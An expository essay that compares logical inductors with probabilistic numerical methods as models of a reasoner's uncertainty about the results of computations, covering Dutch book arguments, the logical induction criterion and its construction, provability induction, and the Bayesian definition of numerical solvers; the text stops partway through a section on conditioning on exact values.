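# Logical inductors and probabilistic numerical methods as models of bounded credence

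## Being uncertain about the result of a computation

A bounded credence is the degree of belief of a reasoner without enough computing power to work out everything its knowledge implies. For example, a mathematician who knows the definition of π has enough information to determine its $10^{100}$th decimal digit, but she still cannot say whether that digit is a 7. Standard probability theory rules out this kind of uncertainty because it treats a reasoner as certain of whatever follows from what she knows. Two mathematical models allow it. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities day by day as a theorem prover publishes its results. A probabilistic numerical method, or solver for short, estimates one unknown quantity, such as an integral, from a limited number of calculations and returns a probability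 distribution over the answer.

A small integral shows the predicament. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, take the number

$$F = \int_{-3}^{3} \exp\left(-\sin^2(3x) - x^2\right)\,dx .$$

A computer can evaluate the function under the integral sign at any given $x$ in nanoseconds. The integral $F$ has no simple analytic value, so the computer has to estimate it from finitely many values of the function. The trapezoidal rule joins those values with straight lines and adds up the area beneath. It gives 1.755 with seven points, at the whole numbers from −3 to 3, and 1.207 with thirteen points, half a unit apart. The true value is about 1.143. The calculation involves no randomness, and the formula fixes $F$ before anyone evaluates the function, but someone who stops after seven points still shouldn't be sure that $F$ is close to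 1.755.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but does not know its output. She may not know the input, because it depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty. She cannot resolve it by thinking alone, and once she sees the coin, she should update her beliefs using Bayes' theorem. Alternatively, the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she has not had time to work it out. This is logical uncertainty. Her knowledge already settles the answer, so she can find it by thinking, without any new observation. Practical problems usually involve both kinds. An engineer who simulates a bridge in a storm is unsure how hard the wind will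 blow and what her equations imply for the bridge at a given wind speed.

People hold logical credences all the time, and some are plainly better than others. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that a reasonable credence that a large number $N$ is prime, before any divisibility tests, is about $1/\ln N$, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near $10^{100}$. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his co-authors felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which Zhang had not proved, but they could not say by how much.

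### Why coherence forbids the doubt

A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a reasoner believes a claim. If her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3, she regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Her credences are coherent when they satisfy the laws of probability, given all the logical relations between the claims. Credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.4 in heavy rain are incoherent, because heavy rain can't be more likely than rain.

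Yuan reduces coherence for sentences of a formal language to three conditions: a trivially true sentence gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get the same probability, and the probability of $A$ equals the probability of "$A$ and $B$" plus the probability of "$A$ and not $B$". Given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so the first two conditions give every theorem probability 1, whether or not anyone has found a proof.

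Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point more sharply with the claim $\varphi$ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose $\varphi$ is true. Then arithmetic proves it, and since a theorem follows from anything, "1 + 1 = 2" implies $\varphi$. The laws of probability require $P(A) \le P(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$, which is the rule violated in the rain example. So a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of $\varphi$ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If $\varphi$ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and her credence in $\varphi$ must be 0. In neither case can she have a credence of 0.1, which almost everybody would call sensible. Similarly, since the integral $F$ is about 1.143, a coherent reasoner who knows the formula gives "$F$ is greater than 1.2" a probability of 0 before the first evaluation.

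Logical omniscience is the idealisation that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of her knowledge. A logically omniscient chess player who has just read the rules knows whether White can force a win. If such a reasoner starts from the axioms of arithmetic, she can be unsure only about sentences that those axioms neither prove nor refute. Conditioning does not make her more like a human reasoner, because it changes her credences only when she learns a sentence to which she had not already given probability 1, and she had already given probability 1 to anything she could prove.

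The usual defence of coherence is a betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave in the 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own credences, that together lose money for certain. Such a set exists exactly when the reasoner's credences are incoherent. For example, someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather.

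Applied to arithmetic, the argument makes an absurd demand. Suppose again that the digit is a 7, and that a reasoner with credence 0.1 sells, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. She is certain to lose 90 cents, since the digit could not have been anything else, and the bookie only has to know the digit to exploit her. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit this objection to the philosopher Ellery Eells and conclude that a reasoner has to be logically omniscient to be safe from de Finetti's bookie. The extent of the demand depends on how the axioms are written. The encyclopedia entry *Dutch Book Arguments* lists a version that requires probability 1 only for the tautologies of propositional logic, and broader ones that require it for all logical truths or all necessary truths. The claim that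 the digit of π is a 7 is not a tautology of propositional logic, so the narrowest version does not require certainty about it. But even that version demands a lot of computation, since a truth table for a formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ rows.

A reasoner is calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, and sees rain on eighty of them, is badly calibrated. A reasoner can be calibrated about logical facts and still be incoherent about them. For example, she might assign 10% to each of the ten possible values of every digit of π. Exactly one of her ten claims about each digit is true, so she is perfectly calibrated, but coherence would require her to assign 1 to the correct value and 0 to the other nine. Her calibration requires no knowledge of π, since she would do equally well on a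 string of nothing but 7s. If we count only her claims that a digit is 7, her calibration depends on how often 7 occurs in π, and nobody has proved that its long-run frequency is one in ten. Calibration therefore means little unless we know which claims are being averaged.

### Earlier attempts

Philosophers and statisticians saw the difficulty early. Although Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, took probability to be "the logic (rather than the psychology) of degrees of belief", Garrabrant and colleagues trace to him both the recognition that coherence requires logical omniscience and a first proposal for a weaker condition that a limited reasoner could meet.

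The statistician Leonard Savage returned to the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). His example was a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she has to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that takes the cost of thinking into account.

Ian Hacking's reply of the same year, *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted as Hacking 2012), opens with that example. Hacking proposed tying the laws of probability to what a person knows. She must give a logical truth probability 1 only once she knows that it is a logical truth, and a sure loss shows that she is irrational only if she was in a position to foresee it. On this view, selling the ten-cent ticket was not irrational, because the seller had not ruled out that the digit was a 3.

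Hacking's amendment removes the absurd demand but replaces it with very little. Suppose a reasoner is 99% sure, for no reason at all, that the $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 9, and spreads the remaining 1% over the other nine values. She also passes the relaxed test, since she has not ruled out that the digit is a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues object more generally that suspending the rule $P(A) \le P(B)$ until somebody proves that $A$ implies $B$, as Hacking and others propose, leaves open which probabilities to hold in the meantime. A bounded reasoner nearly always has to assign probabilities before such a proof is available.

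Numerical analysts met the same problem in practice. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) begins its history in 1896 with Henri Poincaré, who wrote an unknown function as a power series with normally distributed coefficients and asked for its probable value at a new point, given its values at $n$ others. The inputs to a calculation completely determine its rounding errors, but in 1947 John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine concluded that "we best treat them as random variables". Rounding dominated the early statistical work, and *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2017) places the first explicit statistical model of numerical error in the literature on rounding that Hull and Swenson summarised in 1966. The error in the estimate of 1.755 for $F$, however, comes from evaluating a continuous curve at only seven points, so the estimate would be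 just as bad in exact arithmetic.

Two people studied that second kind of error. Al'bert Sul'din, at Kazan, assumed that the function being integrated was a path of Brownian motion, the jagged random curve that physicists use to model a drifting particle. He showed around 1960 that the trapezoidal rule then has the smallest mean squared error of all rules that use the same points. Mike Larkin, who worked for the UK Atomic Energy Authority and from 1969 in Kingston, Ontario, could use the same assumption to get a distribution for the integral. In his approach, which he set out for integrals in 1972, Brownian motion is the prior and the computed values are the data, and the result is a normal distribution centred on the trapezoidal estimate. Larkin noted that this distribution also gives confidence limits. Oates and Sullivan regard returning a distribution instead of a number as the defining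 property of a probabilistic numerical method. The idea had little effect at the time. Few of Larkin's colleagues knew what he was doing, and computers were too weak to make it practical.

### Two models and one remark

The logical inductor continues Hacking's approach. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the bookie. They treat credences as market prices and require that no trader whose strategy a computer can generate in polynomial time should make unlimited profits at limited risk. Somebody who knows the 87,653rd digit of π can still take 90 cents from such a market, but the requirement excludes an efficient method that keeps winning, digit after digit. It also rules out the reasoner with her baseless 99%, if she makes a habit of it. They prove that a computable algorithm meets the requirement, and they derive many other good properties from it, including coherence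 in the limit and forms of calibration. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and acknowledge that the algorithm wastes resources, does not select which questions to work on, and has good properties that hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast they arrive.

The solver follows Larkin's approach of conditioning a prior over functions on the values it has computed. Hennig and colleagues defend the use of probability here by arguing that probability theory covers missing information as well as chance. A solver has finitely many values of the function, and an exact answer would in principle require infinitely many. This defence leaves out the fact that whoever runs the solver on $F$ knows the formula, which determines every value. The solver avoids logical omniscience because its prior omits the formula and treats the function as a black box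 that returns one number per query. Each new value then serves as an observation, as the coin did for the observer with the two wires. Logical uncertainty then has the form of empirical uncertainty, and the ordinary laws of probability apply again, but the solver ignores most of what the user knows.

In their survey of related work, Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction "similar in spirit" to probabilistic numerics. They distinguish the two by scope, since probabilistic numerics gives probabilistic answers to individual numerical questions, whereas logical induction assigns probabilities to all queries in a formal language. They do not compare the guarantees of the two approaches.

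Inductors and solvers differ in scope, but they overlap. The claim "$F$ is greater than 1.2" is a sentence about the output of a program, so an inductor over a suitable theory assigns it a probability, as does a solver's distribution for $F$. To compare the two, we need to know how far this overlap extends, whether a solver's answers to many numerical questions are as consistent with one another as an inductor's probabilities, and when each guarantee takes hold. A solver gives an interval for $F$ after seven evaluations, whereas the inductor's theorems describe its behavior as the number of days goes to infinity.

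An inductor's prices are safe only from efficient traders. The reliability of a solver's interval depends on its prior. When Hennig and colleagues ran a solver with a very smooth prior on a jagged function, its error estimates were far too small. The claims that the inductor is coherent only in the limit, and that the solver works at once but on only one quantity, both need checking against the theorems.

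## Credences as market prices: the logical induction criterion

A logical inductor expresses credences as prices for shares, each worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues define a market as a computable sequence $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \ldots$, where $\mathbb{P}_n$ gives every sentence of a formal language a rational price between 0 and 1 on day $n$. Anyone may buy or sell at these prices. The definition sets no standard for how good the prices must be, so a sequence that always prices every false sentence at $1 is also a market. The logical induction criterion separates good markets from bad ones.

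The division into days separates what a reasoner already believes from what she could still work out. Most people see at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but they have to stop and count when a sentence of the same form has fifteen or so ones. Garrabrant and his co-authors picture a reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. On day $n$ she fills in column $n$, using the earlier columns and whatever computing time the day allows. Their algorithm writes only finitely many entries in each column and leaves every other sentence at 0. Such a 0 doesn't indicate disbelief, since a sentence and its negation can both be at 0 on an early day.

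### Published theorems and plausible worlds

The reasoner gets her evidence from a deductive process, a computable procedure that publishes a finite set $D_n$ of sentences by day $n$ and never withdraws any. It resembles a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. This process eventually publishes every theorem, but a theorem whose shortest proof is a billion characters long does not appear until day one billion.

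A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Plausible worlds can be badly wrong about arithmetic. For example, if prg is a slow program, a plausible world may make "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" both true, because truth tables don't connect the two sentences. The world stays plausible until the published theorems rule out the combination. This loose standard is useful because a reasoner can check by truth table whether an assignment to any finite list of sentences is plausible, whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether it is consistent with arithmetic.

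The logical induction criterion uses Hacking's idea that a sure loss shows a reasoner to be irrational only if she could have foreseen it. Under the criterion, a bet counts as a sure loss once it loses in every plausible world, and which worlds are plausible depends on what the deductive process has output so far.

### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a rule that issues buy and sell orders each day. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader might buy four shares of the true equation, sell three of its denial, and sell one of Goldbach's conjecture. The order costs $4 \times 0.90 - 3 \times 0.05 - 0.98 = 2.47$ dollars. After the process has published that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three shares of the denial.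 It owes a dollar on the Goldbach share if the conjecture is true, so it is 53 cents ahead in that case and $1.53 ahead if the conjecture is false.

The size of an order may depend on the prices. In general, the trader's strategy for day $n$ has the form

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\phi_1 - \phi_1^{*n}) + \dots + \xi_k\,(\phi_k - \phi_k^{*n}),$$

where $\phi_i^{*n}$ stands for the price of the sentence $\phi_i$ on day $n$. Each bracket means "receive one share and pay its price". The coefficient $\xi_i$ is the number of shares, with a negative number for a sale, and it has to be a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example that compares $\phi$ with "not not $\phi$". If $\phi$ is cheaper by $\delta$ dollars, the trader buys $\delta$ shares of $\phi$ and sells $\delta$ shares of the double negation. The two are worth the same in every plausible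 world, so the trader gains $\delta^2$ dollars, or one cent for a gap of ten cents. It gains this whatever $\phi$ is about.

A trader is efficient if a computer can write out $T_n$ in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in $n$. Polynomial time is a convenient choice. A stricter limit, such as one of order $n^2$ steps, would give an inductor that runs faster but detects fewer patterns.

To value a trader's position in a world, take the cash it has received, less the cash it has paid, and count each share at $1 or $0 according to that world. A trader exploits the market if the set of all these valuations,

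$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\},$$

is bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader can lose only up to some fixed amount, and there is no limit on what it can gain.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process doesn't publish the equation until day 101. By day 100 the trader has spent $50, and its worst valuation is a loss of $50 because the equation is still false in some plausible world. On day 101 all such worlds are ruled out, and the trader has 101 shares worth a dollar each, for which it paid $50.50. It gains another 50 cents every day from then on, and so exploits the market.

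A trader can also exploit a market without ever holding a share that pays out. Suppose arithmetic can prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but can prove neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ alone. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process publishes the disjunction, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

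The requirement about gains is easy for traders to meet, because their holdings need a high value in only one plausible world on each day. Suppose the price of a sentence tends to 0 although the theory cannot refute it. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar. Its number of shares grows without limit, and on every day there is a plausible world in which each share is worth a dollar. This trader exploits the market even if the sentence is false. An inductor's price for an irrefutable sentence therefore cannot tend to 0, and by a symmetric argument its price for an unprovable sentence cannot tend to 1.

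A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader exploits the market relative to a given deductive process. In de Finetti's argument, one set of bets is enough to show that a reasoner is incoherent, but no finite run of losses shows that a market fails the logical induction criterion, however bad its prices were. Suppose a market sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a million days and then charges the full dollar. It loses half a million dollars to a trader that buys one share a day during that period, but it may still be a logical inductor.

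### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

Traders' orders depend on the day's prices, which must in turn withstand those orders. Unless traders are restricted in some way, there may be no such prices. For example, an expressive enough language contains a sentence $\chi$ that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of $\chi$ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, $\chi$ is true, and the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents, $\chi$ is false, and the trader receives 50 cents for a share worth nothing. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every possible price. With a new sentence of this kind each day, it would exploit any market, so there would be no logical inductors.

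The trader's order jumps from +1 to −1 at a price of 50 cents, which the continuity rule forbids. A permitted trader could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order smoothly in between, ordering nothing at exactly 50 cents. If a trader's order is continuous and it buys at one price and sells at another, it must order nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule as meaning that traders see prices only to finite precision. They also prove that an inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences converge to 50 cents. The price gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

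Traders can earn almost as much when their trades must vary continuously with price. For example, the rule "buy if the price is below 90 cents" can become "buy a full share below 89 cents, and a fraction that shrinks to zero as the price rises from 89 to 90". Most proofs about inductors start with a trader that has a sharp threshold and then smooth the threshold in this way.

### Building an inductor

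Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm pools all efficient traders in one "trading firm" and each day searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm first needs a list of the efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, it runs the program in pair $k$ on input $n$ for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, trader $k$ places those orders, and otherwise it places none. The step limit ensures that the list contains only efficient traders, and every efficient trader appears on it somewhere. Trader $k$ starts on day $k$, so only finitely many are active at a time.

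The algorithm limits losses before adding up the traders' orders, because otherwise one trader's losses could exceed another's gains. It runs each trader in many copies, with budgets of $b = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ dollars. A copy with budget $b$ permanently stops trading once the trader's loss reaches $b$ dollars in some plausible world. Until then, the algorithm shrinks each order just enough to keep the loss from exceeding $b$ in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has a maximum possible loss, so a copy with a budget above that loss is never capped and trades exactly as the original would.

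The firm gives trader $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. Trader 3 with a budget of $5 thus counts for 1/256 of its normal size. Since no copy can lose more than its budget, the firm as a whole can lose at most

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars. If one copy's gains grow without limit, so does the fixed fraction of them that goes to the firm, and the other copies can take away no more than $2. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm exploits it too. The sum over budgets is infinite, but the algorithm can compute a ceiling on what a trader could have lost by day $n$. All copies with budgets above the ceiling place the same orders, so it adds them up in one step.

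The remaining task is to find prices that the firm cannot exploit. On a given day, the firm's orders mention only finitely many sentences, say $m$, so a set of prices for them is a point in an $m$-dimensional cube. Take any such point and adjust each price by the firm's order at those prices:

$$\text{new price} = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \text{old price} + \text{shares ordered})\big).$$

The adjustment adds shares to dollars, which has no economic meaning, but it is continuous and maps the cube into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, the firm buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, since any other order would move the price. A share is worth between $0 and $1 in every world, so the firm's orders cannot make a profit in any of them.

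The fixed point is 50 cents for $\chi$ and the smoothed trader above, and $1 for a trader that buys one share at any price.

A fixed point may have irrational coordinates, so the algorithm approximates it. It searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every assignment of truth values to the $m$ sentences. Continuity guarantees that such lists exist near the fixed point, and checking a list takes finitely many steps. Over all days, the firm gains less than $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$ dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

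The pricing step doesn't use the theorem prover, since it protects the market under every assignment of truth values, including absurd ones. Apart from whatever the traders compute for themselves, theorems affect prices only through the traders' budgets. Suppose one trader always buys "1 + 1 = 2" and another always sells it. Once the process has published the equation, the seller is losing in every plausible world. Unless the price is already close to $1, the seller's copies run out of money one after another, while the buyer's surviving copies can stake their winnings. The price then has to rise to keep the firm's gain below the limit.

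The scheme resembles Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, in which an ideal predictor mixes the forecasts of all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. An important difference, according to Garrabrant and his co-authors, is that each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the whole sequence of observations, while a trader only has to spot a single flaw in the current prices. If $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" both cost 30 cents, a trader can buy the pair for 60 cents and be sure of a dollar. The only information the algorithm needs from the prover is a stream of statements such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true" and "sentence 8517 is false."

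### Pricing theorems before anyone has proved them

A reasoner who gives every sentence probability 0 until she sees a proof, and 1 afterwards, is right about every theorem in the end. She is also useless, because she never runs ahead of the prover. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor does run ahead. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be a sequence of theorems such that a computer can write down $\phi_n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Their theorem of provability induction states that

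$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) = 1 .$$

If the sentences are all refutable, the limit is 0. In the formula, $n$ indexes both the sentence and the day, so the theorem concerns the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$. The proofs may be far longer than the sentences. Suppose the prover needs one day to prove the first sentence, ten days for the second, a hundred for the third, and $10^{n-1}$ for $\phi_n$. For large $n$, the price of $\phi_n$ is still close to \$1 by day $n$.

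For example, suppose that prg is a program whose running time grows very fast with its input and whose output is always 0, 1 or 2, although arithmetic cannot prove this in general. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "prg($n$) is 0, 1 or 2". Each $\phi_n$ can be proved by running prg on $n$ and checking the output. The proof may take an enormous time, but writing down the sentence takes almost none. So the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows, although the prover proves $\phi_n$ only much later.

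If the theorem fails, then for some $\varepsilon > 0$ the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is below $1 - \varepsilon$ infinitely often. The proof constructs a trader that waits for such a day, buys one share of $\phi_n$, holds it until the process has published $\phi_n$, and then repeats. Every $\phi_n$ is a theorem, so the process eventually publishes it. The trader never holds more than one share, so it never risks more than a dollar. But each completed purchase earns more than $\varepsilon$, so the trader's total gains grow without limit, which contradicts the criterion.

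The sketch needs two repairs. The threshold at $1 - \varepsilon$ has to become a ramp, as before. The trader also has to check whether its last share has settled, which may take longer than polynomial time allows. So on day $n$ it spends only about $n$ steps on each check, and treats a share as outstanding until a check succeeds. This slows the trader but doesn't prevent it from exploiting the market, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline.

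Although the theorem pairs sentence $n$ with day $n$, it also implies that the inductor eventually keeps up with two new sentences a day. This is because $\phi_2, \phi_4, \phi_6, \ldots$ and $\phi_1, \phi_3, \phi_5, \ldots$ are both efficient sequences of theorems, so the theorem applies to each. The same argument works for $\phi_{n^2}$, or with any other polynomial in $n$ as the index.

Provability induction applies only where a fast program can list the true sentences. It doesn't determine a price for "the $10^n$th digit of π is a 7", because no known fast program picks out the values of $n$ for which this is true. The calibration theorems cover such claims. Provability induction also doesn't determine the day by which prices become accurate, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that convergence may take a very long time.

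### The price of a number

To compare inductors with solvers, we also need an inductor's credence about a number, such as the integral $F$ from the introduction. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this with logically uncertain variables, which are formulas $X(\nu)$ with one blank, $\nu$, for which the theory proves that exactly one value fits. A trivial example is "$\nu = 0.5$", and a more interesting one is "$\nu$ is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise", assuming that the theory settles the conjecture. The output of a long computation also qualifies. Because the variable has a single fixed value, all the uncertainty about it is logical.

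For simplicity they treat variables whose value provably lies between 0 and 1. The integral $F$ fits after rescaling. Its integrand is never negative and never above 1, and the range of integration has length 6, so $X = F/6$ lies between 0 and 1. A theory that can define integrals, such as standard set theory, proves this. The expectation of $X$ on day $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{P}_n\big(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”}\big).$$

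A logical inductor's expectation of a variable $X$ between 0 and 1 is the average of its prices for $n$ claims of the form "$X$ exceeds this threshold". This adapts the identity that the mean of such a random variable equals the area under the curve $\Pr(X > x)$. The number of thresholds, $n$, increases by one each day, a rate that *Logical Induction* calls fairly arbitrary.

On day 10, the thresholds for $F$ itself are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and so on up to 5.4. Suppose "$F > 0$" is priced at 1, "$F > 0.6$" at 0.9, "$F > 1.2$" at 0.4, "$F > 1.8$" at 0.1, and the rest at 0. The average of the ten prices is 0.24, so the inductor's expectation for $F$ is $6 \times 0.24 = 1.44$. The same prices also give a rough distribution for $F$. The credence that $F$ lies between 0.6 and 1.2, which it does, is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$.

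The threshold formula always gives a value between 0 and 1 because it averages prices. A more obvious definition, which multiplies the lower end of each interval by the price of "$X$ lies in this interval" and adds the results, fails for an inductor whose prices do not yet reflect that $X$ has only one value. If all ten intervals had a price of $1, the sum would be $0 + 0.1 + \dots + 0.9 = 4.5$, although $X$ cannot exceed 1. The threshold formula does not correct the prices themselves. On an early day, "$F > 1.8$" may cost more than "$F > 1.2$", in which case the differences between prices don't form a distribution.

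As $n$ grows, $\mathbb{E}_n(X)$ converges to the average value of $X$ over all worlds consistent with the theory, weighted by the inductor's coherent limiting prices. The theory settles every comparison of $F$ with a rational number, so all these worlds agree on $F$ and its expectation tends to the true value of about 1.143. Expectations also become additive. If the theory proves that $Z_n = a_n X_n + b_n Y_n$ for an efficient sequence of such equations with bounded coefficients, the difference between $\mathbb{E}_n(Z_n)$ and $a_n\mathbb{E}_n(X_n) + b_n\mathbb{E}_n(Y_n)$ tends to 0. The difference between the expectation of $F$ and the sum of the expectations for its left and right halves therefore tends to 0. A version of provability induction also holds. If the theory proves that every variable $X_n$ in an efficient sequence is at least 0.3, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, $\mathbb{E}_n(X_n)$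 is at least $0.3 - \varepsilon$ for all sufficiently large $n$.

A solver's evidence about $F$ comes from values of the integrand at chosen points, while an inductor's comes from published theorems, which may state such values, an upper bound on the integrand, or the symmetry of its graph about 0. Every efficient method of turning such facts into better prices, including the trapezoidal rule, is available to some trader. The inductor can therefore use knowledge of the formula that a solver's prior leaves out, though the criterion doesn't fix how soon it does so.

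### What the algorithm lacks

Garrabrant and colleagues assess their algorithm against seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. By their count it has twelve, including coherence in the limit, calibration and trust in its own future beliefs. In their shorter 2017 paper, they note that they designed logical inductors to have only two of the twelve, computability and safety from efficient Dutch books, and that the other ten follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. They admit that readers may disagree about how well the algorithm does on some of the twelve.

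One property that logical inductors lack comes from the logician Haim Gaifman, who wanted a reasoner that sees more and more instances of a general claim, and no counterexample, to approach certainty about the claim. In the prg example, an inductor's price for "prg($n$) is 0, 1 or 2" tends to 1 as $n$ grows, but its price for "prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2" stays below some number less than 1, because the theory cannot prove the generalisation. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can have Gaifman's property, so anyone who insists on it has to give up something else on the list.

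The authors consider two other cases interesting but unclear. Mathematicians give sensible answers about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, although in classical logic everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. People also count old facts in favour of a new theory. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, yet it counted as strong evidence for the theory. An ideal Bayesian would have taken the anomaly into account for every possible theory from the start, so it could not later raise the probability of a new one.

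The algorithm is also far from efficient. Each day it searches for prices by trying one list after another. Even with only whole-cent prices for ten sentences, there would be $101^{10}$ lists, or about $10^{20}$, each with 1,024 truth assignments to check. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They offer inductors as a theoretical standard, like Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor, and as a replacement for the omniscient reasoners in economic and game-theoretic models. They contrast this with probabilistic integration, which they regard as an immediate practical tool.

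The last failure concerns Savage's demand that a theory account for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues accordingly ask that a reasoner direct her effort at the claims that matter for her decision, and work on them no more than the decision requires. Their algorithm does not allocate effort this way. The deductive process outputs theorems in its own order, and the market prices whatever sentences the traders mention. A user who needs $F$ to two decimal places cannot make the inductor evaluate the integrand at one more point or postpone work on Goldbach's conjecture.

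## Credences as posteriors about a numerical quantity

The user of a solver chooses the question and decides how much work to spend on it. Jon Cockayne, Chris Oates, Tim Sullivan and Mark Girolami give the general definition of such methods in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*. It starts with an unknown state $x$. In an integration problem, $x$ is the whole integrand, which a computer can evaluate anywhere but not everywhere. The solver therefore works from $A(x)$, where the information operator $A$ reduces $x$ to a finite list of numbers, such as its values at $n$ chosen points:

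$$A(x) = \big(x(t_1), \ldots, x(t_n)\big).$$

The user wants to know the quantity of interest $Q(x)$, here the integral of $x$. To infer the integral from the list, the solver needs a prior $\mu$, a probability distribution over possible states, and an update rule $B$. The rule takes the prior and the data $a = A(x)$ and returns a distribution $B(\mu, a)$ over the possible values of $Q(x)$. A probabilistic numerical method is the pair $(A, B)$.

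Like the definition of a market, this definition sets no standard of quality. Even the ordinary trapezoidal rule qualifies, as an update rule that ignores the prior and puts probability 1 on a single number. The standard comes from a second definition. A method is Bayesian if

$$B(\mu, a) = Q_{\#}\,\mu^a ,$$

where $\mu^a$ is the prior conditioned on $A(x) = a$, and $Q_{\#}$ means "push this distribution through $Q$". In an integration problem, this amounts to keeping only the functions that agree with the computed values, integrating each of them, and reporting how the results are distributed. Once the user has fixed the prior and the information operator, there is essentially only one Bayesian answer. The four authors considered "lossless" as an alternative name, because a Bayesian method uses everything in the data.

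### Conditioning on exact values

We usually apply Bayes' theorem to noisy measurements. Someone who weighs a stone on an unreliable scale multiplies her prior for each possible weight by the probability of the reading given that weight, then rescales the result. A solver's data are exact apart from rounding. A function either equals 4/9 at $t = 2/3$ or it doesn't, and under a typical prior the functions that match the data exactly have a total probability of 0, so Bayes' theorem gives 0/0.

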